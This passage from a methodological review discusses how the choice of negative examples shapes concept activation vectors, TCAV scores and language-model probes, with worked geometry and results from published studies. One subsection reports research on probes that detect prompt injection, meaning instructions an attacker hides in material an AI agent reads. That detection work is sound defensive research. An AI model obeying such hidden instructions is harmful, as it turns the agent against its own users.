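An idealised layer makes this exact. Suppose that each feature k of a picture, such as stripes or an outdoor setting, adds its own fixed vector d_k to the activations. If a share q_k of the positives and a share r_k of the negatives have the feature, then

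m₂ − m₁ = Σ (q_k − r_k) d_k.

If all the positives show stripes and none of the negatives do, stripes have a weight of 1. If 20% of the positives and 60% of the negatives are outdoor scenes, the outdoor setting has a weight of −0.4, so the direction labelled "striped" also points away from outdoor scenes. Features in a real network do not add up this neatly, but the formula shows that choosing the negatives sets r_k, the share of negatives with feature k, for every feature at once.

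### One set of portraits, two findings

Consider a layer with two activations. The first measures whether a person is present, and the second whether that person looks female (positive values) or male (negative values). The mean activations are

- (3, 1) for female portraits
- (3, −1) for male portraits
- (0, 0) for random pictures of objects.

An analyst tests the concept "female" with the female portraits as the positive set. Using random negatives gives the direction (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1). Using the male portraits as opposite-concept negatives gives (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2). Neither direction is scaled to unit length. The table shows the conceptual sensitivities of five photographs from a class such as "barbell".

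| Photograph | Gradient of the class logit | Sensitivity along (3, 1) | Sensitivity along (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.5) | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Both columns use the same network, photographs and female portraits, yet the first score suggests that "female" raises the logit for the class and the second suggests that it lowers it. Both scores are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. The score of 0.8 means that for four of the five photographs, a small step in the direction from the average object picture to the average female portrait would raise the logit. Most of that step adds a person, since (3, 1) lies only 18 degrees from the first axis. The score of 0.2 means that changing the person from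 male to female would raise the logit for only one photograph. Audits for protected attributes are usually meant to measure the effect of this second change.

Another fit, with male portraits as positives and the same random negatives, gives the direction (3, −1). All five sensitivities are positive, and "male" scores 1.0. The "female" and "male" directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although their labels are opposites, so the network is evidently responding to people. An analyst who tested only "female" against random pictures would miss this. The linear classifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because portraits are easy to tell from objects.

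### What random negatives bring in

Random negatives are popular mainly because they are easy to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau prefer them for this reason to examples of a contrary concept, which are often harder to get. They note that Broden, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, has about 50 examples of a typical concept, while random pictures are available in almost any number. The same random pictures can also serve as negatives for many concepts, so "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" can all be compared against one set.

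Random negatives also suit concepts that have no obvious opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) studied activation steering, which adds a direction to a language model's activations to change the text it writes. They wanted directions for story genres, but a genre such as fantasy has no clear opposite, so they took the mean activation over stories of one genre and subtracted the mean over general training text.

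Their results also show why the analyst has to subtract something. When they used the genre means alone, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same five most closely associated words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, the list for fantasy included "enchanted" and "mystical", and the list for science fiction included "interstellar". The model's activations share a large offset unrelated to genre. Any negative set from the same model would remove most of this offset, so the need to remove it is not a reason to choose one kind of negative over another.

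With random negatives, every difference in subject, source and style between the positive and negative examples enters the direction. In *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024), the positive examples for a text concept are sentences from the Wikipedia article about it, and the negatives are sentences from more than 25,000 randomly sampled articles. The positives share a topic, but also anything else peculiar to that article, such as recurring names or frequent use of the past tense. For images, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared directions for the same concepts and found that the source can matter even between two collections of ordinary photographs.

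Random negatives can also make a network seem to have learned a relation between concepts. Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosine similarities between directions for colours that could not occur together in one shape. They concluded that the network had built in this exclusion, so that its "red" direction also means "not blue" and "not green". However, the difference of means would give this result even for a network that stores the three colours on separate, perpendicular axes. Let red pictures average (1, 0, 0), blue ones (0, 1, 0) and green ones (0, 0, 1). A random pool with equal parts of each has mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the "red" direction is

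(1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3).

Its cosine similarity with the "blue" direction is −0.5. The "not blue" part comes entirely from the blue pictures among the negatives. Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers and pictures with several shapes, so this arithmetic only partly applies to their case. But it does mean that their cosine similarities alone cannot show that the network encodes the exclusion.

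### When random negatives contain the concept

Nothing in the definition of a random negative excludes the concept. If the concept is "person" and the pool consists of holiday photographs, many of the negatives will show it. Let p be the share of negatives that do, and let m₀ be the mean activation of the rest. If the contaminating pictures resemble the positives in every other respect, their mean is also m₂, and

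m₂ − [p m₂ + (1 − p) m₀] = (1 − p)(m₂ − m₀).

Contamination of this kind shrinks the difference by the factor 1 − p but does not change its direction. With p = 0.3, the difference keeps 70% of its length, and scaling it to unit length removes that change. Fisher's discriminant also keeps its direction if both kinds of picture vary equally around their means, because the contamination then adds variance only along the line between the means. However, the estimate becomes less precise, because the difference shrinks while the random scatter around it does not.

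Contamination lowers the classifier's accuracy more visibly. If a fraction p of the negatives contain the concept, even a perfect detector of the concept would label them as positive. With positive and negative sets of equal size, its accuracy could not exceed 1 − p/2, which is 85% for p = 0.3.

This loss of accuracy can be harmless, as the portraits show. If the analyst replaces the random objects with random portraits, half of them female, the negatives average (3, 0) and the direction is (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1), which differs only in length from the direction found with male portraits. Because half of the negatives show the concept, accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Yet this direction isolates the difference between female and male, which the more accurate direction fitted against objects did not.

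Contamination does turn the direction when the contaminating pictures differ from the positives. If their mean is m_c, the difference becomes

(1 − p)(m₂ − m₀) + p(m₂ − m_c).

The second term contains whatever distinguishes the analyst's chosen examples of the concept from the examples that happen to be in the pool. For instance, let the first activation respond to stripes and the second to flat, close-up surfaces. The positives are close-ups of striped cloth with mean (1, 1), and the ordinary negatives average (0, 0). The contaminating pictures show striped awnings and shirts at a normal distance, with mean (1, 0). Without contamination the direction is (1, 1). With p = 0.3 it is

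0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 1).

Both sets now contain stripes, so the stripes partly cancel, but the close-up surface does not. For an input with gradient (1, −0.8), the sensitivity changes sign, from 0.2 to −0.1. If every negative showed stripes, the direction labelled "striped" would be (0, 1), which represents only close-ups.

### Negatives labelled as lacking the concept

Concept-absent negatives remove the contamination but require labelling. They are also usually closer to the positives than a general pool, because both sets come from the same labelled collection. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted directions for the visual signs that dermatologists look for in skin lesions, using random lesion images as negatives gave accuracies of 50 to 65%. Using images labelled "absent" for the sign raised this to 60 to 75%. Contamination may explain part of the improvement, but it is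 unlikely to explain all of the low accuracy, because it would limit accuracy to 65% by itself only if 70% of the random images showed the sign.

The absent labels created a new problem because several of the signs come in opposed versions, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), and both versions use the same absent images as negatives. With these negatives, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with its opposite and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused it.

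Simple geometry supports them. Place the mean activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that no two groups are closer than any others. The similarity between the "regular" and "irregular" directions then depends only on the negatives:

| Negative set | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Absent images for both directions | 0.5 |
| Random images, with equal parts of all three groups | −0.5 |
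| Each version against the other | −1 |

The other two corners are 60 degrees apart when seen from the "absent" corner and 120 degrees apart when seen from the centre of the triangle. With absent negatives, both directions share the component "some vascular structure rather than none", just as the "female" and "male" directions shared "person". Analysts who use cosine similarity to look for entanglement therefore need to check whether the two concepts share a negative set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither kind of negative gave medical directions that could support meaningful TCAV scores.

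Absence labels also do not control for an object's surroundings. A negative set without horses can have far fewer pastures than a positive set of horse pictures. *Probing the Probes* fitted directions for 148 kinds of object, using 50 positive and 50 concept-absent pictures for each. Pictures generated to match the "car" direction showed road and vegetation. The "building" direction relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. When the test pictures were given random backgrounds, average accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, against 50% for guessing. The new backgrounds may have made the pictures look unnatural, which could account for some of the drop.

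A larger sample barely improves the difference of means here, because if 99 out of 100 positives share a background, the one exception hardly changes the average. *Probing the Probes* suggests adding hard negatives, which are pictures without the concept that a first classifier mistakes for examples of it, such as a pasture with no horse. In the formula at the start of the section, these negatives raise r_k for the pasture towards q_k, so the pasture term cancels.

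The same study found that such pictures have much in common with the positives. It fitted directions using these mistaken pictures as the positive set, without any examples of the concept, and these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the usual ones. By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Analysts should check hard negatives before adding them, because some may show the concept but be mislabelled.

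### Opposite and complementary concepts

Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because directions for related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. To fit a relative CAV, the analyst uses positive examples of one concept as the negative examples for another. Whatever the two concepts share cancels out, as the person did in the portrait example, leaving the fine distinction between them.

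A relative CAV also contains no information about what its two concepts have in common, because adding the same vector to both means leaves m₂ − m₁ unchanged. When the negatives are random objects, photograph 2 in the portrait example has a sensitivity of 0.9 towards female portraits and 1.5 towards male portraits. Its relative sensitivity is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, which is negative even though both concepts raise the logit. It would also be −0.6 if both concepts lowered the logit, by 1.5 for "female" and 0.9 for "male". A relative score of 0.2 therefore does not show that moving towards female portraits lowers a class's logit.

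The choice of rival matters too. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) fitted directions towards the handwritten digit 0 from each of the other digits. These directions differed according to the starting digit, so no single one represents 0 in general. The differences were clearest with a method Walker proposes, which builds the direction from pairs of examples on either side of the border between two digits. With that method, the direction from 7 to 0 was similar to the one from 9 to 0 but not to the one from 6 to 0. Walker suggests that turning a 6 into a 0 takes a different kind of change from turning a 7 into a 0.

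Walker also tested whether adding the direction between digits 1 and 2 to the direction between 2 and 3 gives the direction between 1 and 3. This always holds for unscaled differences of means, because the mean for digit 2 cancels, but it may not hold for directions fitted in other ways. Walker's boundary method passed the test much more often than standard linear classifiers did. An analyst who uses classifiers should therefore fit each comparison directly rather than infer it from two others.

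With more than two rival concepts, the analyst can use a complement set. For "striped", Kim and colleagues combine the dotted and the meshed pictures into one negative set, and they treat the other two textures in the same way. If the sets are equally large, the three differences of means add up to zero. For any input, the three sensitivities before scaling therefore also add up to zero, and at least one must be negative unless all are zero. Suppose that for one zebra photograph, a move from a plain surface towards stripes would raise the logit by 3, towards dots by 1 and towards mesh by 0.5. With complement sets, the sensitivities are

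- striped: 3 − (1 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25
- dotted: 1 − (3 + 0.5)/2 = −0.75
- meshed: 0.5 − (3 + 1)/2 = −1.5.

If all zebra photographs were like this one, "dotted" would have a TCAV score of 0 even though dots raise the logit. The score would only mean that dots raise the logit less than the other two textures do on average.

Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their published experiments. According to the caption of their main chart, its scores are relative, including those that link "female" to aprons and a racial group to ping-pong balls. These scores are therefore comparisons with rival concepts, although in the text Kim and colleagues describe "female" simply as highly relevant to the class "apron".

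### Matching everything but the concept

Matched negatives resemble the positives in every measured feature except the concept. In the formula, they make q_k equal to r_k for each of those features, which removes the feature from the direction. The ideal is a pair of pictures that differ only in the concept. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs to obtain the true directions for their tests. For the cartoon birds, they randomised the part that defines the class and kept all other parts identical. Analysts can rarely control photographs this closely, so they have to edit the picture or search for a close counterpart.

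The class label is an especially important feature to match. Pfau and colleagues require each sub-concept to have the same number of examples from every class. Otherwise a test can become circular: if most of the "red" pictures come from one class, the "red" direction includes that class's other features, and a step along it will tend to raise the class logit whether or not the network uses colour. Pahde and colleagues stamped dates onto skin photographs, but only onto those of melanomas, so a "date" direction found by comparison with random photographs would also contain "melanoma". Comparing dated melanomas with undated ones avoids this.

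Matching has two weaknesses. One is that it controls only the features the analyst has measured. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, warn that topic, style and length can enter a difference of means, and that imbalances may remain even in deliberately balanced data. To test the effect in a language model, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The mean-based directions then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction. When they steered the model with these directions, a score that combines the strength of the concept with the quality of the text fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

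Xenos and colleagues propose a partial remedy for features without labels. They collect examples of several other concepts and look for directions along which activations vary widely for the target concept but not, on average, for the others. They then keep only the part of the mean difference that lies along these directions. In the test with the skewed topics, this reduced the similarity with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543, without using topic labels. The method still depends on the choice of negatives, since it can filter out only the kinds of variation that the other concepts show. The evidence comes from steering, and they did not measure TCAV scores.

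The other weakness of matching is that the analyst must decide which features belong to the concept. Female portraits, for example, may show long hair more often than male ones. Matching on hair length removes it from the direction, which is right if the analyst wants to study a person's sex apart from hairstyle, but wrong if the analyst wants to know how the network responds to women as they usually appear in photographs.

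### From the question to the pool

These difficulties are easier to handle if the analyst writes the question as "C rather than what?" before collecting any negatives. The answer determines the pool:

| Question | Negative set |
|---|---|
| A woman rather than no person? | Pictures without people, from the same source as the portraits |
| A woman rather than a man? | Male portraits matched for framing, age and setting |
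| Stripes rather than another texture? | Dotted and meshed cloth from the same collection |
| Stripes rather than none on the same object? | Edited pairs with and without stripes |
| Fantasy rather than ordinary text? | A random sample of general text |

The analyst can then work through the following steps.

1. Draw up a list of features other than the concept that might differ between the sets, such as source, class, background, framing or text length. Estimate how common each one is in both sets, and replace or rebalance examples where the shares differ widely.
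2. Look at a random sample of the negatives and count how many show the concept. If none out of 50 do, the share in the pool is probably below 6%. If some do, check whether they resemble the positives, because contamination turns the direction only if they differ.
3. Fit the rival concept against the same negatives. If "female" and "male" both score high against random pictures, what they share is probably driving both scores.
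4. Avoid choosing a pool by its accuracy or stability alone. Pfau and colleagues recommend, where several concept sets are possible, the one with the least variation in the scores that arise by chance. That criterion makes real effects easier to detect, but a pool of objects could meet it and still answer the wrong question about women and men.
5. Put the negatives into the label of every reported score. "Female against male portraits: 0.2" and "female against random objects: 0.8" can stand side by side in one chart without contradiction.

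## What happens when the negative pool is changed

Few published experiments keep the positive examples fixed and change only the negatives. The most informative one on images is the skin-lesion experiment in which Nicolson and colleagues fitted directions for the same clinical signs against two kinds of negatives.

### The skin-lesion experiment

Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 on validation images, so a randomly chosen melanoma has a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind.

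The concept images came from derm7pt, a separate collection of lesion photographs in which experts had labelled clinical signs such as streaks and vascular structures. The labels mark each sign as regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent. Nicolson and colleagues also hand-labelled three possible confounders, which are features that are not part of the lesion but could mislead the network: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

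Nicolson and colleagues used 70 images per concept and drew the random negatives 30 times, which gave 30 directions per concept. Even with "absent" negatives, accuracy for the clinical signs was at most 75%. Accuracy for the confounders reached 80 to 90%, which they attribute to the simplicity of those features.

The similarities between concepts were a clearer reason for caution. With "absent" negatives, the directions for opposed signs, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often each other's nearest neighbours. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the concepts shared a negative set.

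Shared negatives can make two directions similar even when the concepts are unrelated. Suppose an analyst draws two "positive" sets and one negative set, all equally large, at random from the same images. The three means then differ only by sampling errors e₁, e₂ and e₀. If each direction is a difference of means, the two directions are e₁ − e₀ and e₂ − e₀. In a high-dimensional layer, their dot product is close to ‖e₀‖² and each has a squared length close to 2‖e₀‖², so their cosine similarity is about 0.5. With separately drawn negatives for each direction, it would be about 0. Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers and averaged over refits, so the 0.5 figure does not apply to their results. Still, anyone who compares concepts by cosine similarity should draw a separate set of negatives for each concept.

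### Why the scores hardly moved

Although the similarities changed, Nicolson and colleagues found no qualitative difference between the TCAV scores from the two negative sets. With either set, many of the clinical signs had consistent scores across layers, and the irregular or atypical signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The ruler's direction was much more accurate than the directions for these signs, but its scores were less consistent, falling above chance at one layer and below it at another.

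Geometry helps to explain how a direction's neighbours can change while its score does not. In the equilateral triangle of "regular", "irregular" and "absent" images, switching from absent to random negatives makes the "regular" and "irregular" directions dissimilar instead of similar. Yet the "irregular" direction itself turns by only 30 degrees, so its old and new versions have a similarity of 0.87. For a gradient that points in a random direction, the chance that two concept directions give sensitivities of opposite sign is

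arccos(c) / 180°,

where c is their cosine similarity. A turn of 30 degrees gives 17%. Real gradients are not random, but the formula shows why a change that rearranges the neighbours may leave most signs alone.

Changing the negative pool also affects some concepts more than others. Where the rest of the network is linear, the score for a difference-of-means vector depends only on whether the positives or the negatives have the higher average logit. Suppose the average melanoma logit is 2 for images with irregular structures, 0 for those with regular structures and −0.5 for those with none. A random pool with equal numbers of each has an average logit of 0.5.

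| Positive set | Difference from absent images | Difference from random images |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular structures | 2.5 (score 1) | 1.5 (score 1) |
| Regular structures | 0.5 (score 1) | −0.5 (score 0) |

Irregular structures have the highest average of these three groups, so no mixture of the groups can reverse their sign. Regular structures lie in the middle, and their score depends entirely on the pool. An analyst checking whether the pool matters should therefore look at concepts with moderate effects as well as those with the strongest.

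A less reassuring explanation is that both "irregular" directions point partly towards melanoma itself. Doctors treat irregular signs as evidence of melanoma, so the images that show them probably include a larger share of melanomas than either negative set does. Both directions would then score high for melanoma even if the network ignored the irregular signs. Balancing the share of melanomas between the positives and the negatives would test this.

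Nicolson and colleagues trusted neither set of scores for the clinical signs, because accuracies were low with random negatives and similarities were odd with "absent" ones. The agreement between the scores does not resolve either concern, since two directions can share a component that corresponds to neither label. The problem is also not easy to spot in published work. Nicolson and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 2023 study of skin-cancer diagnosis but could not tell from it which negatives had been used to compute its directions.

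### Replacing the whole dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues made a larger change in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. They studied a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and fitted directions for 32 concepts twice, once with pictures from a collection called ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with pictures from Pascal (10,103 images). They used 60% of each collection for fitting, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The directions found their concepts well on held-out pictures from the same collection, with a mean AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept had little in common:

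| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Table | 93.4% | 93.5% | 0.060 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |

"Ceiling" had the highest similarity of all 32 concepts and "rock" the lowest. The mean was 0.087. (The study's text gives an average of 0.078, which is the median of the listed values.) At a similarity of 0.087, the two directions would have sensitivities of opposite sign for 47% of random gradients, close to the 50% for perpendicular directions.

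Whether a cosine similarity of 0.087 between two concept vectors differs from chance depends on their number of dimensions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the rule that two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The last block of a ResNet-18 has 512 features. If the analyst averages each feature over positions, the standard deviation is 0.044, and 0.087 is only about two standard deviations from zero. If the analyst flattens the 7 by 7 grid into 25,088 entries, the standard deviation is 0.006, and the same similarity is far beyond chance, though still too small for the two directions to be interchangeable.

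This experiment cannot isolate the effect of the negatives, because the positives changed with them. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the two collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to have a person or an animal on the bed. For most concepts, the difference in dogs mainly affects the negatives, but the difference in bedrooms also changes the positive examples of "bed". Another result suggests that the negatives are not the only cause. NetDissect labels individual units of a network by how well their activity overlaps with marked objects, and it does not use a negative set to fit a direction. Its labels still differed greatly between the collections for 60 of 123 units. One unit was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

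Combining positives from one collection with negatives from another to separate their influences mixes differences between the collections into the concept vector. Suppose the first activation responds to sofas and the second to the photographic style of a collection. In ADE20k, pictures with a sofa average (1, 0) and those without average (0, 0). In Pascal, the averages are (1, 2) and (0, 2). Subtracting the average without sofas from the average with sofas gives the intended direction, (1, 0), within each collection. Subtracting the Pascal average without sofas from the ADE20k average with sofas gives (1, −2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the intended direction. A fairer test keeps the positives fixed and compares two negative pools from the same collection as the positives.

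Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection whose pictures resemble the network's training data. To measure this resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on each collection to reproduce the original predictions. According to the supplement, this succeeded for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20k seems to be the closer match, though an imperfect one.

Sometimes a new dataset changes the direction less than this. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares directions computed from different collections of questions. In one language model, Gemma-3 12B, the directions from two collections and from all three pooled had pairwise similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. Part of that similarity is automatic because the pooled data include the separate collections. The third collection's direction, taken from a much earlier layer,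 was not aligned with any of the others.

### Probes in language models

The clearest test of negatives in language models comes from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A probe can detect signs of such an attack in the model's activations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that the negatives in standard training data come from other points in the conversation or follow different reading material, and none of them has the formatting of an attack. A probe can use any of these differences instead of the injection.

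The remedy was to add matched negatives. For each attack that used a formatted template, the new training data included a "clean twin" with the same position and the same tool output but no injection. They also included every moment of conversations without an attack, so the negative set grew as well as changing in kind. The classifier stayed the same. The table gives medians over six models for two groups of tests:

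| Measure | Group 1, standard data | Group 1, matched negatives | Group 2, standard data | Group 2, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| "Twin" (lower is better) | 59 | 17 | 39 | 6 |
| "Plain" (higher is better) | 97 | 96 | 89 | 58 |

In the second group, the AUC hardly changed, although the twin measure improved from 39 to 6. What a probe responds to can therefore change a lot with little effect on an overall accuracy figure. The matched negatives also worsened the "plain" measure in the same group, from 89 to 58. All of these figures concern detection, and the effect on a TCAV score could be larger or smaller.

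Research on whether language models represent truth has also changed the negatives, but it changed other parts of the procedure at the same time. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied 16 models using statements that were true, false or neither. The "neither" statements concerned invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. While common probes contrast true statements only with false ones, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted an "is-true" direction and an "is-false" direction, each against all other statements, so the "neither" statements served as negatives for both. They found that the two directions were not exact opposites and concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

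When the analyst contrasts true statements only with false ones, the "false" direction is the "true" direction reversed, so their cosine similarity is −1 whatever the model does. Adding a third group of "neither" statements changes the similarity unless the group's mean lies on the line through the true and false means. Suppose the true statements have their mean at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the "neither" ones at (0, h), with equal numbers in each group. Subtracting the mean of the other two groups from each group's mean gives the directions (1.5, −h/2) for "is-true" and (−1.5, −h/2) for "is-false". Their similarity is −1 for h = 0, −0.5 for h = 1.73 and 0 for h = 3, although the true and false statements have not moved. A similarity above −1 may therefore reflect where the "neither" statements lie rather than an asymmetry between truth and falsehood.

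Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether moving activations along a direction favoured the correct ending of a sentence over a random one. On their standardised measure, the effect was 0.439 for the "is-true" direction from their new method and 0.155 for the difference between the means of true and false statements. This gap may not come from the choice of negatives, because the new method also selects which words of a statement to use, and another method fitted only on true and false statements reached 0.411.

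Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, moved examples from the negatives to the positives. In each of 21 models, they fitted a probe with fictional and invented statements among the negatives, relabelled some of these statements as true, refitted the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. The median share was below 2% for statements about cities, below 4% for medical uses of drugs and below 8% for word definitions. These results suggest that a probe's classifications can stay largely the same after a substantial change in its training sets. However, the positives changed as well, and adding more kinds of statement to them should make the probe more likely to classify a truth as true. The classifications could also stay the same while the probe's direction changed, as long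 as few statements crossed the boundary.

Researchers use both unrelated text and text about a contrasting concept as negative examples, but it is hard to find a comparison of the two that keeps the positive examples the same. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) takes the activations for a concept word and subtracts the mean over 99 baseline words. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses baseline words for one dataset, and for another it contrasts 20 sentences that exemplify a concept with 20 about a contrasting one. Since the first dataset consists of words and the second of sentences, a difference between their results could come from the positive examples or the negative ones.

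Several recent methods specify how to choose negatives. *CG-Probes* (2026) grades patients' questions and pairs each with a higher-grade version on the same topic, because a probe could otherwise learn to distinguish topics, such as liver metastases and parking, instead of grades. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. For images, *ConEx* (2026) takes each concept's negatives from examples of the other concepts it has found, so adding or dropping one concept can change the directions for all the others.

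### Checking a finding with two pools

Published results rarely show how much the negatives matter in a particular case, so an analyst has to test it by comparing at least two negative pools, keeping the positives, layer, classifier and set sizes the same. The pools should differ in the feature the analyst suspects, such as the presence of people or the background. Two pools of street scenes would probably give similar results, but that would be little evidence of what happens with other negatives.

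**Compare the directions.** Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a direction also depends on the random draw of negatives and on randomness in training the classifier. The analyst should therefore fit several directions per pool and compute the average similarity within pool A (c_AA), within pool B (c_BB) and between the pools (c_AB). For differences of means, the similarity without the noise from the draws is approximately

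c_AB / √(c_AA × c_BB).

If the average cosine similarity is 0.64 within pool A, 0.81 within pool B and 0.36 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.36/√(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.5. Random sampling of negatives accounts for part of the disagreement, but the pools would still give directions 60 degrees apart with unlimited negatives.

The analyst should count the inputs whose sensitivity changes sign as well as compare the two TCAV scores, because two pools can both give a score of 0.5 even when every input changes sign. In the portrait example, the "female" direction trained against random objects has a similarity of 0.32 to the one trained against male portraits, and the sensitivity changes sign for three of the five photographs.

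To compare a concept's neighbours across pools, the analyst fits directions for other concepts against each pool, drawing a separate sample of negatives for each concept, and lists the directions most similar to the original concept's. The concepts tested should include rivals and likely confounders. In the portrait example, when the negatives are random objects, "male" would appear on the list for "female", revealing that the two directions share a "person" component. When each sex serves as the negative set for the other, the similarity between the two directions is −1 by construction, so only concepts outside the pair are informative.

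The three comparisons need to be read together:

| Direction across pools | Sign of the effect | Nearest concepts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Same | The finding does not depend on what separates these pools |
| Similar | Opposite | Same | The effect is probably too weak to have a reliable sign |
| Different | Same | Different | Something that both directions share may drive the effect |
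| Different | Opposite | Different | The pools pose different questions, and each needs its own label |

The skin-lesion signs are the closest match to the third row, although Nicolson and colleagues compared different concepts within each pool rather than the same concept across pools. An analyst who checked only the scores would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

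## How many negatives and how many refits

Each new draw of negatives gives a different concept direction, even from the same pool. Soni, Shah and colleagues reported in *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) that results varied with the random seed. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, one of that paper's remedies was to add small adversarial perturbations to the concept examples, which made the directions more stable.

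*Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* measured the variation between draws for three broad concepts. For each concept it drew the negative set ten times and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity. The sets usually held 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The table gives averages over all layers of four networks:

| Network | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
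| RoBERTa (text) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BERT (text) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| data2vec (images) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ViT (images) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The study calls this high robustness, but that description is too strong for the lower values. Two directions with a similarity of 0.59 are 54 degrees apart and would give sensitivities of opposite sign for 30% of randomly oriented gradients. At a similarity of 0.86, the share is still 17%. Noise between draws also limits how similar two related concepts can appear. In RoBERTa, directions for motor vehicles and their kinds had an average similarity of 0.52, and even refits of "motor vehicle" reached only 0.86.

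These similarities need a baseline, because all ten directions share one positive set. Suppose an analyst draws n "positives" and N negatives at random from the same pool, so that no concept separates them. As with concepts that share a negative set, the shared examples alone make the differences of means similar. In a high-dimensional layer, two refits have an average similarity of about

N / (N + n).

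This is 0.5 for sets of equal size and 0.99 for 60 positives and 5,940 negatives. The baseline for a linear classifier may differ, so the values in the table are not directly comparable with 0.5. Still, close agreement between refits does not show that the direction represents a concept. An analyst can find the baseline for a particular method by replacing the positives with a random set and repeating the test.

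The fitting method also affects how similar refits are. *FastCAV* redrew 60 negatives 30 times against 60 fixed positives. On ResNet-50, refits had an average similarity of 0.82 with the mean-based method and 0.40 with the SVM. Across all the networks tested, the averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 with the mean-based method and from 0.22 to 0.45 with the SVM. Medical concepts in chest X-rays showed a similar gap (0.79 and 0.46), although the two methods were almost equally accurate (72% and 71%). Part of the mean-based method's advantage comes from its baseline similarity of 0.5. *FastCAV* attributes the SVM's larger variation to relearning the whole boundary each time with a random training procedure.

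### How fast the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau ask how the variation shrinks as the negative set grows. They keep the positives fixed and let the number of random negatives, N, increase without limit. Their main theorem concerns penalised logistic regression and makes four assumptions:

- The negatives surround the mean of the positives, so that some share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
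- The classifier's constant falls at the rate needed to offset the growing imbalance between the sets.
- The fitted weights approach a fixed limit as N grows.
- Extreme activations are rare enough, which holds whenever activations are bounded.

Under these assumptions, √N times the gap between the fitted weights and their limit approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. The variance of the direction, defined as the sum of the variances of its entries, therefore falls as 1/N. Ten times as many negatives cut the variance to a tenth and the typical distance from the limit to about a third. The third assumption already implies that the direction settles, so the theorem adds only the rate.

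For the difference of means, the same rate follows from the covariance formula Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂. With fixed positives, the second term disappears, leaving Σ₁/N. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive the rate for SVMs and for concept activation regions.

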